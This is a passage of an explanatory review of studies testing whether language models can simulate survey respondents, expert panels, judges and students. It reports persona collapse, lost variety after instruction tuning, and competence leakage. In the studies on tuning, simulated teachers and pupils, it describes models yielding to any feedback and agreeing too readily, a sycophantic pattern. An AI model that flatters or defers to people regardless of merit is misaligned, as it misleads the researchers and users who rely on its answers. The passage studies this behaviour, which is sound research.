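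Models can also make the members of a group too alike, according to work cited by Hu and colleagues, including Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025). Bang and colleagues found that models did this and also exaggerated the gaps between political parties. Both failures seem to occur in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), in which Choi, Young and Ferrara simulated 1,571 respondents to three surveys about false claims on health, climate change and pandemic politics. Each prompt gave the respondent's demographics, attitudes such as trust in science, media habits, and details of the people they talked to.

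These profiles explained only 4% to 23% of the variance in whether real respondents believed the claims or would share them, but 58% to 87% among simulated respondents. Real people with the same profile often disagreed, while simulated ones would usually have given similar answers. The simulated answers also depended almost entirely on attitudes and habits, and very little on social contacts, which did help to predict real answers. Part of the contrast may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged several models' answers for each profile, which removes random variation and so increases the share of variance that the profile explains. But averaging alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, or why social contacts had so little effect on the simulated answers.

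The persona had little effect on responses to app designs and too much effect on responses to false claims. This may be because training data contains a lot about how trust in science relates to belief in vaccine myths, but little about which age groups prefer which layouts. Adding more detail about a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulated respondents modelled on particular individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views.

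### Weak labels and low randomness

Labels such as age or sex usually predict little about a person's answers, so a faithful simulation would give varied answers within each group and only slightly different averages. A model that gives each persona the most likely answer loses that variation and can distort the difference between groups. In the chatbot example, it widens the gap between experts and lay people from 30 points to 100. But if 55% of one group and 80% of another approve of something, the most likely answer is approval in both cases, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 0. Choosing the most likely answer can therefore produce both collapse and stereotypes. This would fit the near-unanimous answers that Kuric and colleagues obtained from one persona at a time, and the strong influence of the profiles in Choi and colleagues' study, though neither study tested the explanation directly.

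Researchers can cause this collapse by choosing a low temperature, but that is unlikely to be the main cause. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its own probabilities. At 0.2, it raises the odds between two words to the fifth power, so a 60–40 split becomes about 88–12. Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still found large distortions. When Kuric and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.2, the share of tasks with significant errors hardly changed (44% and 41%). They tested this only with prompts describing a whole audience, in which the model writes 20 answers in a row and can make each one differ from the earlier ones. Temperature may matter more when a model answers as one person at a time, but Bang and colleagues found that raising it can make each simulated person inconsistent.

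### Uneven training text

Models learn about groups largely from what people write, which covers some things more than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that online text often repeats that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but contains little that resembles a representative survey of who listens to what. A model trained on it would learn the stereotypes and miss the smaller, messier differences. Choi and colleagues looked for this kind of imbalance in an open collection of training text. In 187 relevant passages, misinformation often appeared alongside trust in science, social media use and health literacy, which were also among the traits the models emphasized. They call this analysis exploratory, and it can't show that the text caused the errors.

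Models can also respond more to familiar wording than to meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and GPT-4o-mini rated the morality of short scenarios before and after small changes. People gave an average rating of −2.36 to someone who closed a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in. When the neighbour became an elderly mosquito, their average rose to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.47 to −3.28. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and larger ones may do better, but the example shows that a simulation can match people on a familiar question without responding to the features that matter to them.

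Less evidence supports the idea that models simulate a group poorly because its members write little of the training text. Ma and colleagues expected poorer, less educated and non-white respondents to be harder to simulate, but found the opposite overall. The mismatch between real and simulated tastes, measured from 0 to 1, grew by about 0.01 with each extra year of schooling. White respondents were easier to simulate for popular music and harder for less popular music. In the experiments, however, GPT-4 did slightly better with white and Republican samples, so the effect may depend on the subject matter.

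### Training toward one best answer

Instruction tuning is the best-supported cause of lost variety. If 60% of the people whose writing a base model learned from would approve of something, the model predicts best by giving approval a 60% probability. Tuning changes the goal. In a common form, it rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalizes it for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward ÷ penalty strength), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

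Suppose a base model simulated the chatbot example perfectly, with approval at 40% among experts and 70% among lay people, and tuning then rewarded approval over disapproval by twice the penalty strength in both groups. The odds of approval would rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in each group. Approval would become 83% among experts and 95% among lay people, so each group would be more uniform and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 11. The same reward can also widen a gap when few people would give the rewarded answer. For example, approval rates of 5% and 15% would rise to 28% and 57%. Actual training is more complicated, but a reward for agreeableness would also help explain why the simulated listeners in Ma and colleagues' study liked so much music, as Ma and colleagues suggest.

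Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided (a correlation of −0.94). Above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes/no question, tuning made the simulation worse. Both groups in the chatbot example are more divided than that, so base models might simulate them better.

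A further analysis found that tuning lowered the average score by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers, but raised it by 6.5 through other changes, probably including better instruction-following. Tuning can therefore reduce variety and still improve the overall score. The best base model scored only 15.9. Centaur, the open model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, kept more of the variety on questions that divided people, but it scored 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

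Tuning can also stop a model from expressing unpopular views. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, had base and tuned versions of six open models complete a person's opinion of a group, given an opening such as "I am a Democrat. I dislike Republicans." A third of the prompts stated a dislike. About a third of the base models' completions were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models', even though the researchers had told the tuned models not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant. Base models matched the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time, almost 20 percentage points more often than tuned ones.

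This test measured whether a model would take on an assigned attitude, not whether its answers matched real people's. But the same reluctance would matter for preference data, where some raters dislike both answers. In Kuric and colleagues' study, some real participants openly disliked all the designs, while no simulated participant did.

A base model is therefore worth trying when a question divides people, but there is little evidence yet that it would preserve differences between groups. Hu and colleagues' published comparison of specific groups covers only instruction-tuned models, and their finding about divided questions concerns variety within a population. A base model could reproduce that variety and still produce the same mixture of answers for simulated experts and lay people.

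## Can models reproduce what experts say, including where they disagree?

Since 2011, the Clark Center's expert panels have asked leading academic economists in the United States and Europe whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, monetary policy and other subjects. Their responses are an unusually good record of what experts think and how far they disagree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 language models with 45,983 responses from 179 of these economists to 885 statements. Every model received the same prompt, which described it as an expert academic economist and asked for one of five answers from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", a short justification and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

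Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, giving the experts' most common answer 64.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed at 63.6%, and Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2%. Every model except Grok 4.1 came within one step of the most common answer at least 85% of the time.

The economists gave the most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often than that. This is useful to a developer who wants the mainstream view, but a faithful simulation of individual economists would match the consensus only about 52% of the time. The best model matched it 12 percentage points more often, which made it better at finding the consensus but less faithful to individuals.

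The models also used the scale differently from the experts. The table shows the experts' answers with and without the "no opinion" responses, because the models' prompt did not include that option.

| Answer | All expert responses | Experts who gave an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
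| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

The models almost never agreed strongly, but they were uncertain only roughly half as often as the experts who gave an opinion. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 7.47 compared with the experts' 5.78.

The method explains part of this. Gürdal and Torul used one generic prompt and set the temperature to zero, so each model gave only its most likely answer and left out less common ones such as "Strongly Agree". This setup can test whether a model reproduces the consensus, but not whether it could simulate individual economists or the spread of their views. Still, the method doesn't fully explain why four of the five newest models never chose "Strongly Agree", because a model that reproduced the consensus perfectly would have chosen it wherever it was the economists'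 most common answer.

Gürdal and Torul suspect that instruction tuning makes models avoid strong answers. They therefore also inferred each model's position by comparing its written justification with sample justifications for all five positions. This method put 22.3% of the weight on "Strongly Agree", so the models' reasoning may show more conviction than their direct answers. But the inferred positions matched the economists' most common answer at most 38.3% of the time, far less often than the direct answers did. The sample justifications also came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested.

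### Where economists disagree

The models did worse on statements that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul found that error on the five-point scale was 0.43 points higher for each additional point of standard deviation in the experts' answers, after adjusting for the year and the share of uncertain experts. The models also did worse on more recent statements, but expert disagreement and uncertainty accounted for about three-quarters of that trend.

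Part of this drop in accuracy is unavoidable. If 38% of economists agree with a statement and 35% are uncertain, replacing a few respondents could change the most common answer. Even a second panel of economists would therefore match the first less often on these statements.

The models agreed with one another much more often than the experts did. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two experts. On the most divisive third of the statements, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Gürdal and Torul conclude that a panel of models from different companies lacks the diversity of a human panel.

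The prompt makes some of this agreement inevitable, though. Suppose 60% of economists agree with a statement, 25% are uncertain and 15% disagree. Two economists picked at random will give the same answer about 45% of the time, while models that correctly name the most common answer will always agree. But the models matched the experts' most common answer only 58% of the time on average and matched one another more often, which the prompt doesn't explain. In at least 12% of comparisons, two models must have given the same answer when the experts' most common answer was different, and averaging several models won't remove an error they share.

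The models also matched some experts more often than others. Of the 15 models, 13 were significantly more likely to match a Nobel laureate than an ordinary panel member on the same statement, by about 1 to 3 percentage points. All 15 matched the American panel more often than the European one. Each additional point of confidence an expert reported made a match 1.85 percentage points less likely, so the models would match an expert who reported 10 about 9 points less often than one who reported 5. Gürdal and Torul explain this by noting that very confident economists often hold minority views. A developer might particularly want to hear those views from an expert, but a simulation of the consensus leaves them out.

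A more specific persona can make a model's answers differ substantially. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications as John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist, and as Emmanuel Saez, who favours more government intervention. On 24% of the statements, the two positions were at least three steps apart on the five-point scale. They used these personas to map the other models' views, not to test how well Claude reproduced the economists' own answers, so the contrast could be exaggerated. Both economists have also published a great deal about their opinions, unlike most experts a developer would hire.

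### Similar groups, mismatched individuals

Giarimpampa and colleagues tested whether models could simulate six individual experts who worked in security operations centres, where staff monitor an organization's systems for attacks. Six models received descriptions of these people, including their role and industry, and answered a survey for them ten times. The models' answers for a particular person seldom matched each other, and they matched the person's real answers just as rarely.

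When Giarimpampa and colleagues asked models for the answers of a whole group of practitioners, however, each model gave almost the same distribution every time, and different models gave similar distributions. The models also tended to give moderate answers that reflected general best practice, while the real experts' answers often conflicted.

The same models can be too similar in their group results and still agree little about individual analysts. Suppose two models each simulate the same six analysts, and in both simulations three analysts report that their team uses AI. Both group results are 50%, but if those are the first three analysts in one simulation and the last three in the other, the models disagree about every analyst. This could happen if models can roughly predict what security teams do overall but can't predict from an analyst's job title and industry what that analyst's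 team does.

The survey asked, among other things, how far the person's workplace had automated its work and whether it used AI. Nobody could answer those questions from the kind of description the model was given. A model that gets them wrong lacks information about the workplace, so its errors don't show that it misunderstands how security experts think. A fairer test of simulated expertise would give experts and models the same security alert and ask how serious it is.

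Six experts is also a very small sample, and some of the models were small and old, such as Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison with published surveys is stronger because it doesn't depend on those six people. Practitioners' survey answers shifted between 2017 and 2025, while the simulated answers hardly changed, even though the prompts specified the year.

Each model can also answer consistently while contradicting the others. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arose and the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. That version did not include an attorney persona, but if adding one changed little, a developer who simulated 100 attorneys would get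 a near-consensus for breaking the contract from GPT-5 and against it from Claude Opus 4.1.

### Matching one expert

More information about an expert might be expected to help a model reproduce their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, score business proposals as each of nine experts had. The experts, who worked in language technology research or the IT industry, had rated the proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness.

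Lin and colleagues found that a model given no information about an expert matched that expert's score exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. They then tried showing the model examples of the expert's scores, fine-tuning it on them, and model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters. No method was best for every expert, and even with the best method for each, the model matched between 23% and 46% of the scores.

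Lin and colleagues also asked the experts what criteria they used to score proposals. When the researchers added these criteria to the background information used for editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. One possible reason is that experts rely partly on judgments they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe what they did. A larger model might make better use of the criteria.

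When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same. The reported percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small. But if the figure is roughly right, it changes how one should judge the model, because the best method matched the scores of four of the nine experts at least as often as the experts overall matched their own.

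The model's large errors are harder to excuse. Whenever an expert changed a score, it moved by only one point, while the edited model was off by two or more points in 41.6% of cases. Counting only exact matches would hide this difference, because it treats a one-point error the same as a four-point error.

Accuracy also depended on what the experts were rating, averaging 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness across experts and stages of editing. Random guessing would do better than 4% on an ordinary rating scale, so the model was probably using a different part of the scale from the experts. Such a consistent error may be easier to correct than a failure to recognize which proposals an expert finds innovative.

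### Simulated deliberation

Experts who disagree can often reach a decision by talking, and a developer might hope to simulate that conversation too. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, two experts had separately labelled 825 things that tutors said to students, using categories such as giving a hint or praising the student's effort. Their labels differed in 336 cases, but they then agreed on a final label for all 825.

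For each of these cases, the researchers gave one expert's original label to one copy of GPT-4o and the other expert's label to a second copy, and the two copies debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' final label 47.6% of the time when each copy also had a persona drawn from its expert's PhD thesis, and 52.1% of the time without personas. The personas showed no sign of helping, and the difference of about 15 cases is too small to show that they did harm.

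Both results are weak for a simulation that started with the experts' own labels. If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between them at random would have been right almost half the time. Debates that ended without a decision count as failures, but excluding them would raise the figures only to about 53% and 59%.

The researchers then tried the procedure without those labels. GPT-4o labelled all 825 cases once as each expert, matching the final labels 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. The two simulated experts disagreed in only 110 cases, about a third as many as the real experts. Their debates over those 110 cases reached the final label just 21.8% of the time. (These were the cases that divided the simulated experts, not necessarily the ones that had divided the real experts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

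Adding the debates left overall accuracy at 41.3%, no better than the more accurate persona on its own. The larger problem was that in the other 715 cases, where the simulated experts agreed and so had nothing to debate, their shared label was wrong more than half the time. Two real experts who independently choose the same label give some evidence that it is right, but two personas played by one model can easily make the same mistake.

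These figures measure how often the simulation reached the answer the experts finally accepted. They don't measure how well either persona reproduced its expert's original labels, including those the expert later gave up.

### Forecasters who hardly disagree

Simulations do better when they only have to predict a panel's average. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which collects predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment. They selected 2,368 descriptions of economics experts from a public collection and had GPT-4o answer as each expert in 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025. The prompts also supplied the bank's latest press release, recent economic data and the panel's past median forecasts.

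The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the median real one. For the following year's inflation, the average error was 0.95 percentage points in the simulation and 1.00 in the real panel. The simulation did better on growth two years ahead (0.60 compared with 0.90) and worse on current unemployment (0.20 compared with 0.10). GPT-4o could have reproduced some of the outcomes from its training data, which ended in October 2023. Its accuracy was broadly similar in the six rounds after that date, but that is too few to rule out a moderate decline.

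But the simulated forecasters hardly disagreed. The typical standard deviation of their forecasts for the current year's inflation was 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 in the real panel. In a typical round, at least half of the simulated experts gave the same number. Low temperature can't explain this, because Iadisernia and Camassa set the temperature to 1.

The choice of personas may be part of the reason. To keep the descriptions neutral, the researchers removed any that expressed an opinion, such as scepticism about central banks or optimism about growth. Such opinions could be one reason why real forecasters disagree. All the personas also received the same data, but real forecasters reach different conclusions even though they share most of their public data.

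Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the survey without personas, and the errors differed by only 0.01 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. They contrast this with the work of Hansen and colleagues, who studied the equivalent American survey using personas based on the education, jobs and employers of real panel members. Removing those personas made the forecasts less accurate. More realistic descriptions may therefore improve competence, but this result doesn't show that they improve fidelity.

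The simulated panel could be useful to someone who only wants a consensus forecast. But it would mislead someone who uses disagreement among forecasters to measure economic uncertainty, because it would suggest there is almost none. Avnat and colleagues' simulated physicians also matched the real group's average much better than its spread.

### Judges and law students

A simulation that matches experts may still fail to distinguish them from less experienced people. Testing this requires both groups to do the same task, and the clearest example comes from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had decided in earlier experiments. It concerned a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The materials varied whether the defendant was presented sympathetically or unsympathetically,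 which should have made no legal difference, and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

The defendant's character influenced the judges more than precedent did, whereas the students followed precedent and disregarded sympathy. GPT-4o decided as the students did. Its answers were legally sound, but as a simulation of judges it failed to reproduce almost all of the difference between experts and novices.

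Posner and Saran report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (a summary that Claude drafted and they edited) that they tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The request for a prediction is the better test of simulation because it requires the model to allow for whatever influences real judges, while a model told to decide as a judge may reasonably try to give the correct ruling.

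The human side of the comparison is less certain. If the 31 judges were split evenly, only about eight saw each version of the case. The estimated effect of precedent then comes from comparing about 16 judges with 15 others, which gives a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points. Precedent may well have influenced the judges somewhat without the experiment detecting it. The experiment also used a single unusual appeal, so it can't show how much sympathy matters in ordinary cases.

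In a follow-up, the researchers gave GPT-5 a more routine question that 61 federal judges had answered in an earlier experiment. Participants acted as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. Depending on the state in which they were acting as judges, they had to apply either a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, describes the judges' decisions as inconsistent and occasionally mistaken about the facts or the law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, whether it was a rule or a standard.

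GPT-5 differed from the judges because it was more accurate. This is weaker evidence of a failed simulation than the first experiment, because telling a model to act as a judge does not mean asking it to make a judge's mistakes. The researchers also counted every departure from the law as an error, but some may have been legitimate, since a flexible standard gives judges some discretion and they may have used it deliberately.

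Posner and Saran defend the judges in their first paper. In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome is a strength. They add that unless students judge better than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it resembles students. That argument is not conclusive, because experienced judges may be better in general and still be wrong to let a defendant's likeability affect a particular appeal. Whether the judges or the students decided the case better, GPT-4o did not reproduce the judges' decisions.

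University of Chicago Law School also reports Posner's explanation that models learn the "official story" of the law. Published opinions give the legal reasons for a decision and leave out other influences. A judge moved by sympathy, for example, is unlikely to write that down. Law students learn from many of the same opinions, which could be why GPT-4o resembled them.

This may also help explain why models matched the economists' consensus fairly well. The panel asks economists for their professional opinions, which are often close to what they publish. Experts are probably harder to simulate when what they do differs from what they write, as with doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds.

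## Can a model simulate people who know less than it does?

A child who has not learned to borrow may subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, and get 63 for 82 − 25. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) uses this mistake as an example. The child gets 79 − 25 right, because it needs no borrowing. On a test of ten subtractions, half of which need borrowing, the child scores 50%. A model that solved all ten and then changed half of its answers at random would also score 50%. But it would get some of the problems without borrowing wrong and some of the borrowing problems right, and its wrong answers would seldom match the child's.

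To simulate this child, a model has to avoid using what it has learned about borrowing and make the child's particular mistake, on the same problems and as often as the child does. Experts are easier to match on questions with a right answer that they usually know. If 90% of physicians and 50% of lay people answer a medical question correctly, a model that always answers correctly will match 90% of the physicians but only half of the lay people. This advantage disappears on questions that experts get wrong or that have no right answer, so lay people aren't necessarily harder to simulate in general.

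### Ten-year-olds who hardly ever make mistakes

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real ones in grades 4 to 6 of Norwegian primary schools. The real pupils had given 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 short texts. The questions were true or false, multiple choice, or checkbox, where a pupil had to tick every correct option and no others. A reading test suits this comparison because the text contains most of what a pupil needs, so differences in general knowledge matter less than in a conversation.

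Balog and Bakken split the school classes in half. They used one half as the target for the simulation and the other to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the target half, a model played a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and answered the same questions. They also told the model that the student might not always answer correctly.

The real pupils got 68.7% of their answers right, while the six models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Prompting two of the models in Norwegian as well made almost no difference. The models' distribution of scores was even less realistic than their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.006 between the two halves of the real pupils and 0.634 to 0.773 between the models and the pupils. Random guessing came closer than any model, at 0.518. The guessers' average of 37.8% was further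 off, but their scores varied, whereas nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to full marks.

More capable models were often worse simulators. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right, compared with 95.8% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%, compared with 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In both pairs, the stronger model's scores were further from the pupils'.

### Taking the text away

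Balog and Bakken then limited how much of the text the model could use. Psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children of this age no more than that. In one version of the simulation, the model reads the text before seeing any questions and writes down at most four facts. The researchers then remove the text, and the model answers every question using only those facts. One text describes unusual New Year's traditions, and one question is what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. If the model's four facts are all about other countries, it has to guess between yellow, red and green.

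The other version imitates a pupil who searches the text for an answer. The model sees the question first, picks at most two facts that seem relevant, and again answers without the text. Balog and Bakken took both limits from research on memory and did not adjust them to fit the pupils' answers.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and for two simpler ways of lowering its accuracy. In the last column, 1 would mean that the simulated pupils found the same questions hard as the real pupils did.

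| Who answered | Error in average accuracy (points) | Divergence from the pupils' scores | Correlation with real difficulty of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Model as a typical fifth-grader | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Model told to get about two-thirds right | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Model with random correct answers made wrong | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
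| Model with four facts from the text | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Model with two facts chosen for the question | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

With four facts, the average was almost right and the distribution of scores was much closer to the pupils'. With the other five models, the average was between 4 and 13 points off. But randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones matched the distribution nearly as well, so a realistic spread of scores is weak evidence of a realistic simulation. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so even if they all had the same ability, luck would give their scores a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. Every simulated pupil had the same persona, so much of the spread in the simulated scores may have come from luck rather than from differences in reading ability.

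Random mistakes did worse at matching how difficult the pupils found each question, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when only the ranking of the questions counted. The memory limits helped only a little, since the best correlation for any model was 0.455, barely above the 0.409 from guessing. Guessing probably does this well because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right boxes on the checkbox questions, which the pupils also found hardest. The two-fact version did better on the 82 questions that required inference or reflection, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 for the two models tested.

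The limits on information also don't seem to work by imitating what children remember. Randomly keeping four of twelve facts the model had listed worked about as well as having the model choose the four most important. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting information makes the results more realistic, not that it reproduces how a child reads. They add that a capable model still picks the facts and records them accurately, while a ten-year-old may miss the point or misremember.

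Asking for a weaker pupil worked for one model but not another. When told to get roughly two-thirds of the questions right, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored within about 7 points of the pupils' average. With the same instruction, Llama 3.3 70B's score stayed about 28 points too high. The instruction also specified the target score, which a developer would have to learn from real pupils.

### The competence paradox

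Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the general problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone with partial knowledge. For example, a model that knows how to borrow in subtraction can't forget it when asked to simulate a child who hasn't learned it. Yuan and colleagues argue that this knowledge still shapes each step of the model's answer, and that training models to be helpful and to correct themselves pushes them further toward the right answer. The simulated mistakes may then be superficial changes to an expert's solution instead of the consistent result of a gap in knowledge.

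This position paper includes no experiment, and its argument doesn't prove that a model can't simulate people who know less than it does. A novelist who knows how the story ends can still write a character who doesn't. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can do something similar.

Some earlier researchers were more optimistic, including Milička and colleagues, who titled their 2024 paper *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. They point out that researchers sometimes declare models weak at a task, only for others to succeed with a better prompt. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls their title a shortcut for the more modest claim that models can simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. Later experiments support the modest claim for some models and prompts, but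 also show that the effect is unreliable. A model that makes more mistakes also does not necessarily make the ones a less knowledgeable person would make.

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to solve 100 school maths problems as a weak middle-school student would (*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*). In preliminary tests, a single sentence describing the student as below average had changed nothing, so the researchers listed specific difficulties, such as careless arithmetic and counting on fingers, and asked for realistic mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 74%, but GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 97% to 92%, and OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99%. The o1 model did change its style, hesitating and making errors, but it then corrected them and gave the right answer.

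Asking Claude to check whether its answer suited the persona and then revise it lowered its accuracy to 27%. But when the description also gave the student's race, accuracy under the same procedure was between 88% and 91% for all three racial groups tested. It is hard to rely on a persona that is this sensitive to an irrelevant detail. The study tested whether models follow instructions and included no real students, so 27% may be as unrealistic as 99%.

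### Thinking aloud like a beginner

A simulated beginner can also sound too competent before giving any answer. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), Borchers, Vie and Azevedo used 630 remarks that ten university students had made while solving chemistry problems aloud. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one as a novice would. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model began with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and then solved the whole problem.

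The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving it more detail about the problem and the student's earlier attempts made its remarks slightly more similar to the real ones (an average similarity of 0.19 instead of 0.16), but also wordier and more coherent. It is hard to tell how low these figures are without a human benchmark, such as the similarity between two students' remarks at the same step. The prompt also didn't describe how novices reason, so a more detailed prompt might do better.

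The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 how likely each student was to get the next step right. The students succeeded on about 36% of the steps, but the model predicted 69% on average, and 83% when it had more context. The model was barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. A simulation based on these estimates would make too few mistakes, and often on the wrong steps.

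### Competence leakage in conversation

Teachers in training sometimes practise on simulated pupils, which must keep their misconceptions throughout a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 such conversations. Each simulated pupil had a profile that specified what it knew, how it reasoned and which misconceptions it should keep. In a third-grade subtraction task, 67% of the departures from the profile showed knowledge or methods that the pupil should have lacked. Another 12% showed the pupil recognizing its own misconception or learning from the conversation when it should have done neither. These two kinds of competence leakage made up less than half of the departures in a first-grade addition task. The researchers selected conversations with at least one departure, so the figures don't show how common leakage is.

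Xu and colleagues then tested whether the same leaks would recur. When GPT-5.3, the model behind the original subtraction pupils, received only the teacher's last question, it departed from the profile in 62% of cases. When it also received some form of the preceding conversation, it did so in 70% to 90% of cases. This is partly expected, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the model had leaked during a conversation. But most of the other models showed the same pattern, so testing a simulated novice with isolated questions probably makes it look more faithful than it is.

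More capable models generally leaked less in this study, which seems to conflict with the Norwegian results. The difference may come from the prompts, since Balog and Bakken gave the models little more than an age and a school year, while Xu and colleagues listed the pupil's knowledge and misconceptions. A more capable model may be better at following a detailed description of what someone doesn't know, but no better at working out what a typical ten-year-old doesn't know. Longer reasoning did not consistently help GPT-5.5, and it slightly increased departures in conversations.

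### Changing one's mind too easily

A pupil with a misconception should respond differently to an explanation of that misconception than to an irrelevant explanation. Do and colleagues tested this by giving a model a pupil's wrong answer and then one of three kinds of feedback. If the pupil added ½ and ¼ by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, targeted feedback explains that the pupil needs a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different error, for example by talking about multiplication. Generic feedback only says that the answer is wrong.

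Their selective flip score is the rate at which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted feedback, minus the average of the rates after misaligned and generic feedback. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, so its score was 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) ÷ 2 = 0.10. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.01. Both models mostly solved the problem again once told that the answer was wrong, whatever else the feedback said.

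The prompt did not state the pupil's misconception, though, so the model had to infer it from the wrong answer. The researchers also assumed how a good simulation should respond, without measuring how real pupils respond. Some pupils would find their mistake after being told only that they had made one, so a faithful simulation might score well below 1.

Simulated adults can be too easy to persuade as well. In *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (2025), Chen, Molnar and colleagues had 18 experienced teaching coaches hold 123 written conversations with simulated university instructors. The researchers wrote in the prompt that it was normal to turn down one to four of the coach's suggestions. The coaches reported that the simulated instructors still kept agreeing, whereas real novices are more likely to push back. This is mainly evidence about the coaches' impressions,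 because the researchers had only four recorded sessions with real instructors for comparison. But it points to a problem that removing knowledge wouldn't solve. Real novices often have reasons to reject good advice, such as a lack of time. A simulated lay judge of a debate might also give in to arguments that a real one would resist.

### Giving the model less to work with

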